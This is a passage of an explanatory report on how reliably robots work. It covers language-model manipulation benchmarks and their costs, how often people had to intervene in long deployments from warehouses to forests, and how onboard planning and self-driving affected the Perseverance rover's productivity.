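Robots can fail at tasks with tight geometry even when nobody has hidden anything. *RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 90 simulated puzzles, such as freeing a ring from a post or threading a rope through holes, in which only a few movements will get the parts through the gaps. GPT-6 Astra solved 86% when it had full access to the simulator, including the exact position and shape of every part and unlimited resets. It solved 43% when it had only cameras, the robot's own sensors and a single attempt. Four vision-language-action models (VLAs) that had not been trained on the puzzles attempted 18 of them and solved none.

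The researchers took 15 puzzles that GPT-6 Astra had solved only with full access and gave back one kind of information at a time to find out what was missing. Exact positions alone raised its success rate from 24% to 29%, exact shapes alone raised it to 38%, and both together raised it to 60%. A robot can plan a simple grasp from an object's position, but to pass a part through a narrow gap it also needs data on how far the part extends.

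The models' estimates had the same weakness. Their best estimate of a part's position was typically off by 1.5 millimetres, but their best estimate of its extent was off by 13.9 millimetres on the worst side. When the models worked from sensors, 38% of failed attempts were *execution* errors, in which the commands would have worked but the robot or the part did not move as commanded. Another 25% were *planning* errors, in which the commands could not have worked, and 5% were *perception* errors. The 5% figure understates the effect of poor vision, because Wang and colleagues labelled each attempt by what happened in it, and a misjudged shape often leads to a collision or a slipped grip.

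In an unfamiliar place, a robot may have to find an object before it can handle it. Liu, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *RoboQuest*, put a simulated arm on wheels in a series of kitchens and gave it ten tasks that required searching cupboards, turning objects over to read marks, or working out how a mechanism behaves. Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 23.8% of 500 episodes, and GPT-6 Astra 23.2%. A version of π0.5 trained on 5,000 demonstrations completed one episode in 500.

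The robot's movements were not the main problem. When the researchers supplied the missing information and tested each movement separately, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 80% of the time. That alone proves little, since five such movements in a row would all succeed only a third of the time. But Liu and colleagues also traced each unmet requirement to the first error that the robot had not repaired. For GPT-6 Astra, the causes were:

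- missing evidence (39%), such as a cupboard that the robot never opened;
- a wrong decision despite the evidence (25%);
- a failed movement (23%);
- an object disturbed by an otherwise successful action (13%).

In about a quarter of the failures of the three models analysed, an object needed for the task was still inside a closed drawer, cabinet, box or cover. The hiding place had usually appeared in the camera images at least five times. GPT-6 Astra nearly always ended its episodes by pressing a button to submit its work, but only 27% of those submissions were correct. The limit of 200 decisions explains some of these failures, because models that had few decisions left tended to give up or submit unfinished work. A robot with a whole day available might search for longer.

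Searching can also cause damage. To read a label under a mug full of balls, the models tilted the mug and often spilled the balls, some of which rolled onto the floor beyond the robot's reach. An empty bowl was available for the balls, but no model used it in more than eight of 50 episodes.

This explains an apparent conflict with Du and colleagues, who found mostly physical errors. They measured whether each action achieved its stated purpose, so they would not count a decision to stop searching as an error. Both kinds of error matter, and a better grip would probably not make the robot open the drawers it left closed.

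### Time and cost of each trial

Providers of general-purpose models charge by the amount of text and images processed, and a robot job needs a lot of both. When Fang and colleagues tested their combined system in randomized scenes, an average episode took 4.2 minutes and 26 calls to the language model, and cost $1.74. They then trained the VLA on the system's successful runs so that the VLA could take over earlier. The average fell to 2.4 minutes, 15 calls and $0.96, and the success rate did not fall.

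Harder tasks cost more. Liu and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 3,000 episodes, or $9 each. The cost per successful episode was about $16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, the cheapest model, and $169 for Claude Fable 5.1. In *RoboARC*, solving a puzzle from sensor data took a median of 77 minutes.

A more expensive model can be cheaper overall if failures are costly. On 30 of the tasks used by Fang and colleagues, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 98.7% of episodes at $1.53 each, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 85.0% at $0.26. Opus 5.5 costs $1.27 more per episode but fails about 14 fewer times per 100 episodes, so it is cheaper overall if a failure costs more than about $9. A visit by a paid technician would almost certainly cost more. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 cost $3.29 per episode and succeeded in 99.0% of episodes. If the 0.3-point improvement is real, each additional failure avoided costs nearly $600.

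For some jobs, the delay matters more than the fee. A cube on a table will still be in place if the next command takes half a minute, but a rolling bottle will have moved by then. Fast controllers such as vision-language-action models (VLAs) have to handle such cases, and they fail more easily than the slower controllers when the scene changes.

### From simulators to physical arms

Nearly all of these results come from simulators, and the physical tests are small. In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) used a real arm to stack cups, put blocks through matching holes and place rings on a rod. They gave the model written procedures for one version of each game and then changed the colours, sizes, shapes or goals. The model succeeded in 30 of 45 trials, which took between 3.4 and 67.5 minutes. When the researchers rearranged the scene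 after a success and asked for the same task again, the time fell by half.

The model, Qwen3.8-27B, ran on a single workstation in the laboratory. Running locally is important for remote work because the strongest models run in data centres, which a vehicle under ice cannot reach. However, the success rate is not a measure of unaided work, because the protocol allowed the researchers to stand a fallen object upright or return it to the table. Outside the laboratory, each of those actions would be an intervention.

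Wang and colleagues gave two models eight trials each at guiding a loop along a real bent wire without touching it. GPT-6 Astra completed an average of 65% of the wire in its first four trials and 94% in its last four, while Opus 5.5 improved from 35% to 63%. The models ranked in the same order in simulation, which is encouraging, but this is only one task. Fang and colleagues showed a real two-armed robot putting two pieces of fruit into a bowl. In earlier attempts without the VLA, the general-purpose model never managed to grasp the fruit with the robot's many-jointed hands.

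The worst result on a physical robot comes from StationeryBench, a set of desk tasks for a two-armed robot that Du and colleagues included in their analysis. GPT-6 Astra completed 7 of 100 episodes and repaired 32% of its failed actions, compared with a repair rate of 57.7% across all 12 task sets. The desk tasks may be harder, so the difference does not measure how much performance is lost in moving from simulation to hardware.

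None of these experiments tests endurance. A simulated gripper does not wear smooth, its camera does not gather dust, and its motors do not stiffen in the cold. *LEAF* comes closest to testing a damaged robot when it adds a fixed offset between the gripper's commanded and actual positions, which the two leading models usually corrected. If the offset grew a little every day, an old correction would gradually become wrong.

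Each trial also starts with a working robot and a prepared scene, so a spill or a misplaced tool in one trial cannot affect the next. The 3,303 recordings that Xie and colleagues released total only 89.6 hours of simulated operation, an average of less than two minutes each. Estimating how often a robot would need help over several weeks requires records of robots that have worked that long.

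## Robots at work for hours and weeks: how often people had to step in

Suppose that a robot folds a towel every minute, gets 99% of them right and needs a person to sort out each failure. On average it will need help every 100 minutes, or about five times in an eight-hour shift. A robot with the same success rate that takes ten minutes over each towel will need help about once in 17 hours. The success rate alone therefore does not tell an employer how often somebody will have to step in. For a robot that works without pauses, the mean time between interventions (MTBI) is

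time per attempt / share of attempts that need a person

The share of attempts in which a person has to step in can be much smaller than the share that fail. A robot can put a badly folded towel on the pile and carry on, but it may be stuck if it drags the towel off the table. Single trials also don't reveal the problems that one job leaves for the next, because each trial starts from a freshly prepared scene.

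### An hour of the same job

Tommoro Robotics designed a test for these problems and described it in *Habilis-β* (2026), its paper on a vision-language-action model (VLA) of the same name. A robot repeats one job for an hour while testers count the tasks it completes and the interventions it needs. They count an intervention whenever an attempt runs out of time or an operator aborts it, for example with the emergency stop. Somebody then resets the robot and the run continues.

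In the physical test, a humanoid robot took one object from each of two bins and dropped both objects into a box moving on a conveyor belt. The bins held more than 100 jumbled objects.

| Model | Training recordings | Tasks per hour | MTBI | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Separate attempts | 19 | 46 seconds | 19.6% |
| π0.5 | Play and continuous repetition | 79 | 95 seconds | 67.5% |
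| GR00T N1.5 | Separate attempts | 33 | 54 seconds | 33.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | Play and continuous repetition | 63 | 78 seconds | 57.7% |
| Habilis-β | Play and continuous repetition, sped up | 124 | 137 seconds | 82.7% |

People had to step in 26 times in the hour even with the best model. Tommoro's researchers had noticed in earlier experiments that a model could do well in single trials but deteriorate quickly when repeating the job. They suspect this happens because the usual training recordings stop at each success and so rarely show the disorder that builds up over many rounds. They therefore recorded people steering the robot through the same job repeatedly without a reset, and added recordings of unstructured play. Retraining π0.5 on this material quadrupled its output and doubled its MTBI, but the comparison does not separate the effects of the two kinds of recording.

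A faster robot can have a shorter MTBI without being less reliable at each task. In simulation, Tommoro trained one version of Habilis-β to move faster whenever its gripper was not near an object. Its output rose from 251 to 573 tasks per hour, and its success rate barely changed, from 76.8% to 78.5%. But its MTBI fell from 72 to 39 seconds because it attempted more tasks, and so failed more often, each hour. The faster version would be better for finishing a fixed amount of work, since it needs slightly less help per task, but the slower one could be left alone for longer at a time.

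The test is strict because it counts every failed attempt as an intervention, even if the robot might have corrected it with more time. However, staff also shuffled the bins after five interventions in a row and refilled them if the robot kept failing when they were nearly empty. Tommoro ran the tests itself, on its own model and on versions of the other models that it had retrained.

### Runs of seven hours to a day

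Developers also measured most of the longer runs. The rule of three also applies to hours of operation. Lei and colleagues' juicing robot ran for seven hours in a shopping mall without a failure, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3/7 failures per hour. Its true mean time between failures could therefore be as short as 2 hours 20 minutes.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that a laundry robot made by DYNA Robotics ran for longer, folding more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human intervention. By the same rule, its MTBI is probably at least eight hours. Its success rate was 99.4%, so it must have failed on about five napkins, but none of those failures stopped it. DYNA's robots later folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels were acceptable. These are impressive figures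 for a robot arm, although napkins and towels are flat, uniform and hard to break.

The company Figure released an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid robot sorting parcels, with a claimed accuracy of 95%. The robot sometimes struggled but recovered without long delays. It worked at about a quarter of the speed of an average human worker.

In a much larger run, described in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 two-armed robots spent most of a day packing phones and accessories into boxes while the VLA they shared learned from the results. They made 9,834 attempts in 660 robot-hours. The researchers logged 30 faults on 22 of the robots. Software restarted failed control programs while the other robots kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. But four robots stopped within two minutes of one another when a computer ran out of memory, and they did not return before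 the run ended. Three other faults were also still unresolved by then.

The robots also depended on people between faults. Operators recorded whether each attempt had succeeded and reset the scene for the next one, and the fleet stopped for an hour while they had lunch. Clearing up after a failed attempt is closer to an intervention than emptying a correctly packed box, which is a planned part of such an experiment. In separate tests on two other robots, the model's success rate was 79.2% before this training and 98.3% after it. If the failure rate during the run was between the corresponding 20.8% and 1.7%, about 160 to 2,000 attempts failed, at least five times the number of faults.

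Having people take over the robots would not necessarily have helped. Six operators who attempted the same packing task by remote control succeeded only 75% of the time.

### Weeks in offices, a care home and a reactor hall

A decade earlier, wheeled robots ran for weeks at a time. *The STRANDS Project* put service robots in offices, where they checked fire doors and looked for unusual activity, and in a care home in Vienna, where they guided visitors and accompanied walking groups. Over four deployments in 2014 and 2015, the robots operated for 104 days in total and covered 116 kilometres. A run ended when the robot could not recover from a failure or when an expert had to step in without being asked.

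The 36 runs in 2014 averaged 28 hours. The seven in 2015 averaged 214 hours, or about nine days, and the longest lasted 28 days. The researchers attributed most of the 2014 failures to fragile software, which they then made more robust. The robots did the same kinds of work in the same kinds of building in both years, so unfamiliar surroundings were probably not the main limit on run length in 2014.

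Between these major failures, the robots had many smaller ones. If something pressed the bumper, a safety switch cut off the wheels, and the robot had to ask passers-by for a push. In 2015, this got the robots moving again 177 times. They also tried to recover 1,700 times after failing to find a path, and succeeded 707 times. After getting stuck on carpet, they tried 263 times and succeeded 16 times. A recovery counted as successful if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre. Because the robots could keep retrying, a run of four weeks was possible despite the low success rate per attempt.

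In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) used a four-legged robot to inspect two industrial sites. It spent 49 days at a robotics test facility, where it patrolled twice each weekday and completed 673 of 730 inspections. It then spent 35 days in the hall of the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor in England, where it patrolled every day.

| | Test facility | Reactor hall |
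|---|---|---|
| Missions | 84 | 81 |
| Time spent on missions | 13 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Minor interventions, such as editing the map | 12 | 10 |
| Serious interventions, such as restarting one program | 9 | 1 |
| "Fatal" interventions, meaning a full restart | 4 | 5 |
| MTBI without minor interventions | 78 hours | 140 hours |
| Longest period without a serious or fatal intervention | 14 days | 15 days |

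Some of these failures would not have appeared in a short test. At the test facility, the robot's computer slowed down as heat built up over a long period, which exposed a bug in the software that tracked the robot's position. In the reactor hall, all five full restarts came from a bug that could shut down every program when operators reconnected to the robot, so an unsupervised robot would not have had those failures. Operators were connecting more often than before to adjust the schedule around construction work.

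### People following robots through forests and tunnels

Robots needed help much more often on natural terrain. Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) sent a four-legged robot to map trees in Finland, Switzerland and Britain (*Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*). A safety operator walked behind it with a remote control. The operator stepped in 67 times over 16 missions totalling 4.1 kilometres and 2 hours 50 minutes, or about once every two and a half minutes.

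Most of these interventions lasted less than 20 seconds, and the robot controlled itself more than 90% of the time. The operator usually stepped in because the robot could not find a way forward or kept replanning without making progress. On one mission in Finland, the robot sank up to its body in a bog, and the researchers eventually ended the mission.

These counts do not show what would have happened without the operator. A robot at a dead end might have backed out by itself after a few minutes or stayed there until its battery ran out. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*. Teams of three or four ground robots searched an outdoor course for 16 hidden objects, such as ropes and helmets. An operator could direct the robots in six half-hour missions, and the robots chose where to go themselves in six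 others.

The robots found 90 of 96 objects with an operator and 81 without one. With an operator, they also covered about 11% more ground and went longer between emergency stops. Much of the operator's contribution was steering the search towards promising areas. Direct remote control took only about two minutes per mission.

In one mission without an operator, an added obstacle left a narrow gap that the robots struggled to get through. In the matching mission, an operator got them through. On the last of the three courses, the robots covered about the same area with or without an operator. The value of supervision therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the robots meet an obstacle they cannot handle alone. Six missions of each kind are too few to estimate how often that happens, especially with only two operators, both highly experienced.

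People still supervised the missions that had no operator. Safety staff with emergency stops followed the robots, and a person checked the robots' reports of objects because the software raised so many false alarms. A rescue team could provide this kind of help by radio, but a vehicle under ice would have to operate without it.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

A robot's mean time between interventions (MTBI) depends on what the researchers count. Another reasonable way of counting can change the figure for the same robot by a factor of 25 to 300, so MTBI is a poor basis for ranking these robots.

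| Deployment | One way of counting | Another way of counting |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-packing robots | 22 robot-hours between technical faults | 4 minutes between attempts, when people reset the scene |
| Service robots, 2015 | 214 hours between failures that ended a run | 8 hours if pushes by passers-by also count |
| Inspection robot, test facility | 78 hours of calendar time | 1 hour of missions |
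| Inspection robot, reactor hall | 140 hours of calendar time | 3 hours 15 minutes of missions |

The AutoInspect figures in calendar hours include nights and long waits at the charging station. Those hours are still useful evidence, because the software kept running and some of its bugs took time to appear, but they are weak evidence of how long the robot could walk around without help. If it patrolled all day instead of for less than an hour, it would probably need help much more often than every 78 hours.

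The person who decides when to step in also affects the count. Mattamala and colleagues counted all commands within ten seconds as one intervention because they found that safety operators varied in how they reacted. A nervous operator can make a robot look less reliable by taking over before it can recover. A robot that works poorly can still have no recorded interventions if nobody is nearby to step in. For example, the inspection robot failed to complete 57 inspections at the test facility, but a failed inspection counted as an intervention only if somebody had to change or restart something.

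Researchers also choose and prepare the sites. Staniaszek and colleagues steered their robot around each building to make a map, then marked the inspection points and charging docks. The STRANDS researchers marked areas as off limits to the robot. Mattamala and colleagues did not map their forests in advance, but they avoided a summer site with undergrowth a metre high and found much of the Swiss forest impassable for the robot. When they steered it by remote control through an area too overgrown for autonomous work, it tripped and fell. People would surely have had to step in more often in a randomly chosen patch of forest.

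The most informative comparisons therefore change the robot but keep the site, the job and the definition the same, as Tommoro did, or change only the supervision, as Robinson and colleagues did. Deployment records would be more useful if they also gave the number of interventions per task and the hours of human work those interventions took.

### Which jobs work, and whether they work elsewhere

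Rivière and Denain assessed 14 kinds of work in February 2026 and graded the best robot they could find for each.

| Status | Kinds of work |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking warehouse items, inspecting things underwater |
| In limited use with real customers | Delivering food, carrying people around a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting parcels, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
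| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Only fragments demonstrated | Assembling furniture, cooking simple meals |

Robots that mainly move around are ahead of those that handle objects. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass cannot. Warehouse picking is an exception because the owner can design the building around the robot and keep that environment stable.

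Roboticists said that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that picked 200 items an hour and called for help with each failure would need somebody every half hour with a 99% success rate, and every five hours with a 99.9% rate.

For some other jobs, Rivière and Denain inferred high reliability from the fact that companies keep using the robots. That inference is weak, because a robot can be worth using even if it often needs help. Loki Robotics, for instance, says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual cases required remote control.

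Evidence of *transfer*, meaning success with new objects or in new places, is scarcer than evidence of reliability. Of the six household jobs, Rivière and Denain found reasonable evidence of transfer only for laundry and tidying. Physical Intelligence's robots folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. They also tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though often not at the first attempt. The company Sunday has claimed that its robot can handle cutlery in unfamiliar houses. Most robots that carry things around buildings work in fixed, mapped places, and delivery robots keep to small zones.

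Rivière and Denain advise readers not to assume that skills transfer unless someone has shown that they do, and this still seems right for the newer results. The fleet's VLA had success rates of 93.3% to 99.2% on five tasks, including folding clothes and assembling a stool, and the researchers tested it on robots that had not contributed to its training. But these robots were the same model and did the same tasks. The tests are therefore good evidence that the skills don't depend on one particular machine, but much weaker evidence of how well the robots would work in someone's kitchen.

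### Is novelty the main cause?

Logs from prepared sites do not support the idea that robots need people mainly because they meet unforeseen conditions. In the phone-packing fleet, 19 of the 30 faults began with a computer or network problem and nine with hardware, such as a joint, battery or sensor. The other two involved robots that were not ready for work, for example because they were switched off.

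Of the seven STRANDS runs in 2015, two ended because of bugs in the project's own software and four because of faults in other software or hardware, such as USB drivers and power cables. The seventh ended when a decorator switched the robot off, which is probably the closest any of the runs came to ending because of an unforeseen event in the surroundings.

Robinson and colleagues cite earlier research in which human operators contributed to more than half of robot failures. Staniaszek and colleagues suspected that configuration or hardware problems caused the clusters of repeated failures in their log, but they did not count these separately.

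Developers' impressions are similar. In *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems*, Wienke and Wrede (2017) asked robotics developers in 2015 how often different kinds of defect caused their systems to fail. Hardware ranked highest in the 61 complete replies, followed by configuration, coordination between parts of the system, installation, communication between programs, and logic errors.

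The survey cannot settle the question, however, because Wienke and Wrede left the environment off their list of causes, reasoning that it is not a defect in any component. Eight developers wrote it in, more than wrote in any other cause. Many more might have chosen it if it had been on the list.

The ratings also come from memory, mostly from university researchers working on experimental systems. Nearly half of the 21 typical bugs the developers described were basic programming errors, though they had not rated such errors especially high as a cause of failure. Wienke and Wrede suggest that developers notice these errors quickly and think of them as part of programming, not as system failures. Some developers estimated the time between failures at minutes to a few hours, and others at days to weeks. Some in the second group may have included time when the robot was idle, although the question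 excluded it.

In the forest, the surroundings caused much more of the trouble, but not every obstacle that stopped the robot was novel. Mattamala and colleagues expected some dead ends to stop it, because its detailed map of the ground covered only a four-metre square around it. Bog holes and very dense undergrowth are better examples of novelty, because the researchers concluded that neither cameras nor laser scanners could have detected some of them in advance. They did not count how many of the 67 interventions each kind of obstacle caused.

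Novelty was not the main recorded cause of long stoppages in prepared buildings, partly because of how people set up the sites and kept the logs. Mapping a building removes many surprises before the robot starts work. The fleet's list of faults leaves out failed packing attempts, some of which may have involved an unfamiliar arrangement of objects. A log entry such as "restarted navigation" describes the repair but not the cause, which could have been a corridor blocked with furniture. In natural terrain, the share of long stoppages caused by novelty is unknown.

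Even the distinction between a bug and novelty can be unclear. The inspection robot's programmers presumably did not expect its computer to slow down in the heat, so the slowdown could count as novelty. But by that standard most software bugs would count too, and the claim that novelty causes most failures would be poor evidence of how well robots cope with unfamiliar surroundings.

For unattended work, it is more useful to know what people did when they stepped in. At the two AutoInspect sites, people restarted a program or a computer in at least 15 of the 19 serious and fatal interventions. A monitoring program could do many of these restarts itself, as the fleet's software did, if it could detect the problem, but it could not have pulled the forest robot out of the bog. As engineers automate the restarts, problems with the surroundings will probably make up a larger share of the remaining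 interventions, even if the robots need people less often overall.

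## Mars rovers: time lost to caution and time gained by autonomy

Nobody is on Mars to restart a rover, but a team on Earth checks its work every day or two and decides what it does next. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the American rovers, has published comparisons of the rovers' planned and actual activities. These records cover years of work on ground that nobody had seen up close, and they give separate figures for time lost to problems and time lost to precautions.

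### A rover's working day

The team writes a plan for one or more Martian days, called *sols*, sends it all at once and leaves the rover to carry it out. *The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) describes an example sol for the Perseverance rover. The rover receives its instructions, makes some observations, drives, photographs its new surroundings and sends data to an orbiter. It also takes naps, because while awake it uses more power than its generator supplies.

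If the wheels slip too much, a motor draws too much current or the arm meets too much force, the rover stops and waits for the team. Some of these stops are false alarms. In December 2021, the arm halted while unfolding because a sideways force was 1 newton over the limit, about the weight of a small apple. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues) reports that engineers raised the limit after finding that it left too little room for how the force varied with the rover's tilt and temperature.

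A rover can lose more than one sol to a stop. If a plan covers three sols and the drive fails on the first, the rover cannot do the work planned for its destination on the other two. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the rover's day drifts in and out of step with the team's. On a *constrained* sol, the team has too little data from the previous sol to plan everything it wants to. Early in the mission, the team could not order a drive on such a sol because it did not know exactly where the rover was.

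### How many sols went wrong

*Evolution of the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover's Strategic Planning Process* (Sun, Sholes and colleagues, 2024) compares the plans for Perseverance's first three science campaigns with what happened between June 2021 and September 2023. A *fault sol* is a Martian day on which a failure delayed the campaign.

| Campaign | Sols planned | Sols taken | Sols that advanced the campaign | Fault sols allowed for | Actual fault sols |
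|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crater Floor | 248 | 280 | 150 | 23 | 61 |
| Fan Front | 242 | 246 | 128 | 35 | 52 |
| Upper Fan | 237 | 203 | 102 | 35 | 47 |
| **Total** | 727 | 729 | 380 | 93 | 160 |

About 22% of all sols were fault sols. After the first campaign, the planners doubled their allowance relative to the number of productive sols, but it was still too low for both later campaigns.

Novelty probably explains only some of the fault sols. A sol counts as a fault sol if a drive stops far too early, but also if an important instrument is unavailable or NASA's antennas on Earth fail to send the plan. Sun and colleagues do not break the total down by cause. The rover also had 232 constrained sols, so awkward timing affected more sols than faults did, although the categories overlap.

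Despite the faults, the three campaigns took only two sols longer than planned in total, and the rover filled 21 sample tubes instead of 18. The team made up time partly by cutting the sols set aside purely for observations from 74 to 43. It also ended the last campaign 34 sols early, with three samples instead of four. The mission therefore often gave up some lower-priority science after a fault sol instead of running longer.

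At an illustrative $100 million a year, running the rover would cost about $280,000 per sol, since an Earth year has about 355 sols. The 160 fault sols would then have cost about $45 million, including $19 million for the 67 that the planners had not allowed for. A rover without faults would have done more work for the same money rather than saving NASA the $45 million, because the team is paid whether or not the rover makes progress.

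Dependence on people can also idle a healthy rover. When wildfires closed JPL in January 2025, the team suspended operations for 12 days.

### Time lost to safety margins

A rover can lose time even when nothing goes wrong. Until recently, every Mars rover followed a fixed timetable for waking up, heating its motors, working and sleeping. Planners could not know exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they allowed plenty of time for driving and heating. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* cites a case study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took on average 28% less time than planned. When a drive finished early, the rover often stayed awake until the next scheduled activity, which wasted both time and energy.

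Planners were cautious because an activity that ran too long could force the rover to cancel the next one and everything that depended on it, and the team would then have to work out what had happened. They set the durations so that this would happen in fewer than one plan in 100.

A schedule needs more spare time when each activity has its own margin than when activities share one. Suppose a sol contains ten activities whose durations are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 30 minutes and a standard deviation of 10 minutes. To be 99% sure that each activity fits its slot, a planner has to add about 23 minutes to every one, or nearly four hours in all. With a single shared margin, an hour and a quarter is enough to be 99% sure that all the work fits, because activities that finish early make up for those that run long.

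Activities can share margin in this way only if the rover changes their start times itself, because a timetable written on Earth fixes each start before anyone knows when the previous activity will end. Sharing margin helps less when the delays have a common cause, such as an unusually cold morning that slows the heating of every motor.

### A planner on the rover

In 2016, JPL began developing software to do this. With the On Board Planner, the team sends a list of activities instead of a timetable. The list gives each activity's priority, the time window in which it may run, and rules such as "take these pictures after the drive". The rover then makes its own schedule, in two parts.

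The first part, a scheduler, places activities in order of priority, each in a slot where there is enough time and energy and the necessary parts will be warm. It never moves an activity it has already placed, so it can miss the best schedule. But trying every combination would take too long, because the scheduler shares a 133-megahertz processor with the rest of the rover's software. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner*, say that the scheduler's designers wanted it to finish in an estimated 30 seconds or less.

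The second part, a controller, adjusts the start times once a second. If a drive ends early, the controller can start the next activity at once or let the rover sleep. If a motor is colder than expected, it can extend the heating and delay the activity. The scheduler makes a new schedule when the delay grows too long, or when an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. It did this about 16 times per sol on average, and up to 55 times.

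The planner is a good example of autonomy that requires little ability to handle novelty. It responds to a cold motor or a long drive because its designers knew that temperatures and durations would vary, though they could not predict the values. It cannot detect that a rock is crumbly, which the rover's first coring attempt required. It can reschedule work after a failure but cannot diagnose the cause.

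Introducing the planner still took seven years. Formal testing began in October 2021, about eight months after the rover landed, and the planner took over routine operations on 5 October 2023. In between, more than 150 staff received training, and the team tried the planner on Mars three times. The engineers satisfied 154 requirements in 32 sets of tests. The rover had by then worked under fixed timetables for about 500 sols, so they could convert real plans and rerun them using the planner.

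They also dropped a formal campaign of randomized simulations because they had real flight data. Reich and Chien say the simulations would have been critical if the planner had been in use at landing. Much of the evidence for the planner's safety therefore came from hundreds of sols of closely supervised work in the same place. The first machine sent to a new world would not have that evidence.

### How much more work the rover did

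Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that by 25 September 2025 the planner had run 384 plans covering 656 sols. The team had encountered very few anomalies, and none had forced a return to fixed timetables. The team used these timetables only during solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and blocks communication. By the rule of three, the chance that a similar plan would force such a return is probably below 0.8%. This is a good record, but not one of unsupervised operation. People still wrote each list of activities and reviewed the results, and the record excludes conjunction, when the rover is most on its own.

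The size of the benefit is harder to establish. Chien, Francis and Gaines write in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (2026) that idle time has fallen significantly. A paper put the gain in science productivity at more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

The reliability of the 10% figure depends on what it was compared with, because there is no second Perseverance working without the planner to serve as a control. A comparison with the rover's own earlier record would mix the effect of the planner with changes in the terrain, the driving software and the team's experience. Simulating the old timetables on the same sols would avoid this, but the result would depend on how cautious the simulated planners were.

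The team can mark some activities as optional, meaning the rover does them only if it has time and energy left over. Chien reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols in which the rover completed 96% of these activities, adding about 7.7% to the work it was certain to attempt. This figure could overstate the gain, because the team might have put some of the same activities in a fixed timetable. It could also understate the gain, because it leaves out sols saved in other ways. Chien considers those saved sols more valuable, especially when the rover saves enough energy to avoid spending a whole sol recharging.

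Both figures are well below Curiosity's 28%. This makes sense, because an hour saved is useful only if the rover has energy for another activity that can be done at that hour. At the assumed $100 million a year, a 10% gain would be worth about $10 million a year if NASA values the extra science at the same rate it pays for the rest.

### Self-driving distances

Autonomy has made a more visible difference to driving. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, could drive themselves around obstacles, but SpaceWar reports that they went at most half a metre before stopping to plan the next move. They drove themselves for about 5% of their distance. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) puts the share at about 6.2% for Curiosity, which landed in 2012. Perseverance has a second computer that processes images while the wheels turn, so it does not need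 to stop to plan its next move.

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometres and broke Opportunity's record for the longest distance driven on another world. It took five and a half years, compared with almost 15 for Opportunity. *The Perseverance Rover Reaches Another Milestone* (Gough, 2026) cautions that the comparison is unfair, because Opportunity depended on solar panels while Perseverance has a nuclear power source.

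JPL usually says that Perseverance has driven itself for about 90% of its distance. Maimone and colleagues say the same, but their breakdown up to 11 December 2025 gives a lower share for driving in which the rover chose its own way around hazards:

| What the rover does | Distance | Share of total | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers around hazards by itself | 31.9 km | 75% | 93 metres per hour |
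| Checks the ground but stops at an obstacle | 0.3 km | 0.6% | 91 metres per hour |
| Follows the path sent from Earth | 9.9 km | 23% | 82 metres per hour |

The 75% figure is the better measure of how much the rover steers itself, because the higher figure probably includes stretches where the rover mapped the ground as it drove but followed the team's path. Even in the fully autonomous mode, people choose the destination and mark areas that the rover must not enter.

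The rover was slightly faster when it steered itself, but this may be because people take over on difficult ground. The best evidence that self-driving saves time comes from the trip between the first two science campaigns. The rover covered the 5.1 kilometres in 32 sols, and planners had allowed 64.

Faster driving has less effect on the rest of the mission. In the three science campaigns, the rover spent 145 sols mainly on driving, compared with 163 on sampling and 160 lost to faults. By December 2025, it had driven for only about 467 hours since landing, an average of 16 minutes per sol.

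The longest drives also needed careful preparation on Earth. On 19 June 2025, Perseverance drove 411.7 metres, nearly twice Opportunity's best of 219 metres, and steered itself for 98% of the way. The team had scheduled the drive to start as soon as the motors were warm, and had used the slope of the ground to work out how late the rover could continue before sunlight shone into its cameras. Glare still forces the rover to park by mid-afternoon when it is heading towards the Sun.

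### What stopped the rover on the crater rim

In late 2024, Perseverance climbed out of Jezero Crater, its landing site. Maimone and colleagues describe what went wrong during the climb and in the year after it, which makes their paper one of the more useful records of how a self-driving machine copes with unfamiliar terrain.

The climb began on 28 September on a slope called Summerland Trail. The team expected an easy drive because the slope was moderate and the ground resembled terrain that Perseverance and Curiosity had crossed, but it was much looser than it looked. The wheels slipped, and drives repeatedly ended early even after the team raised the limit on slipping. The team then noticed rocks poking through on the northern side and guessed that the ground there would be firmer. They got the rover across by driving it sideways along the slope, backwards, and sometimes both. It reached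 the top of the trail after about three weeks.

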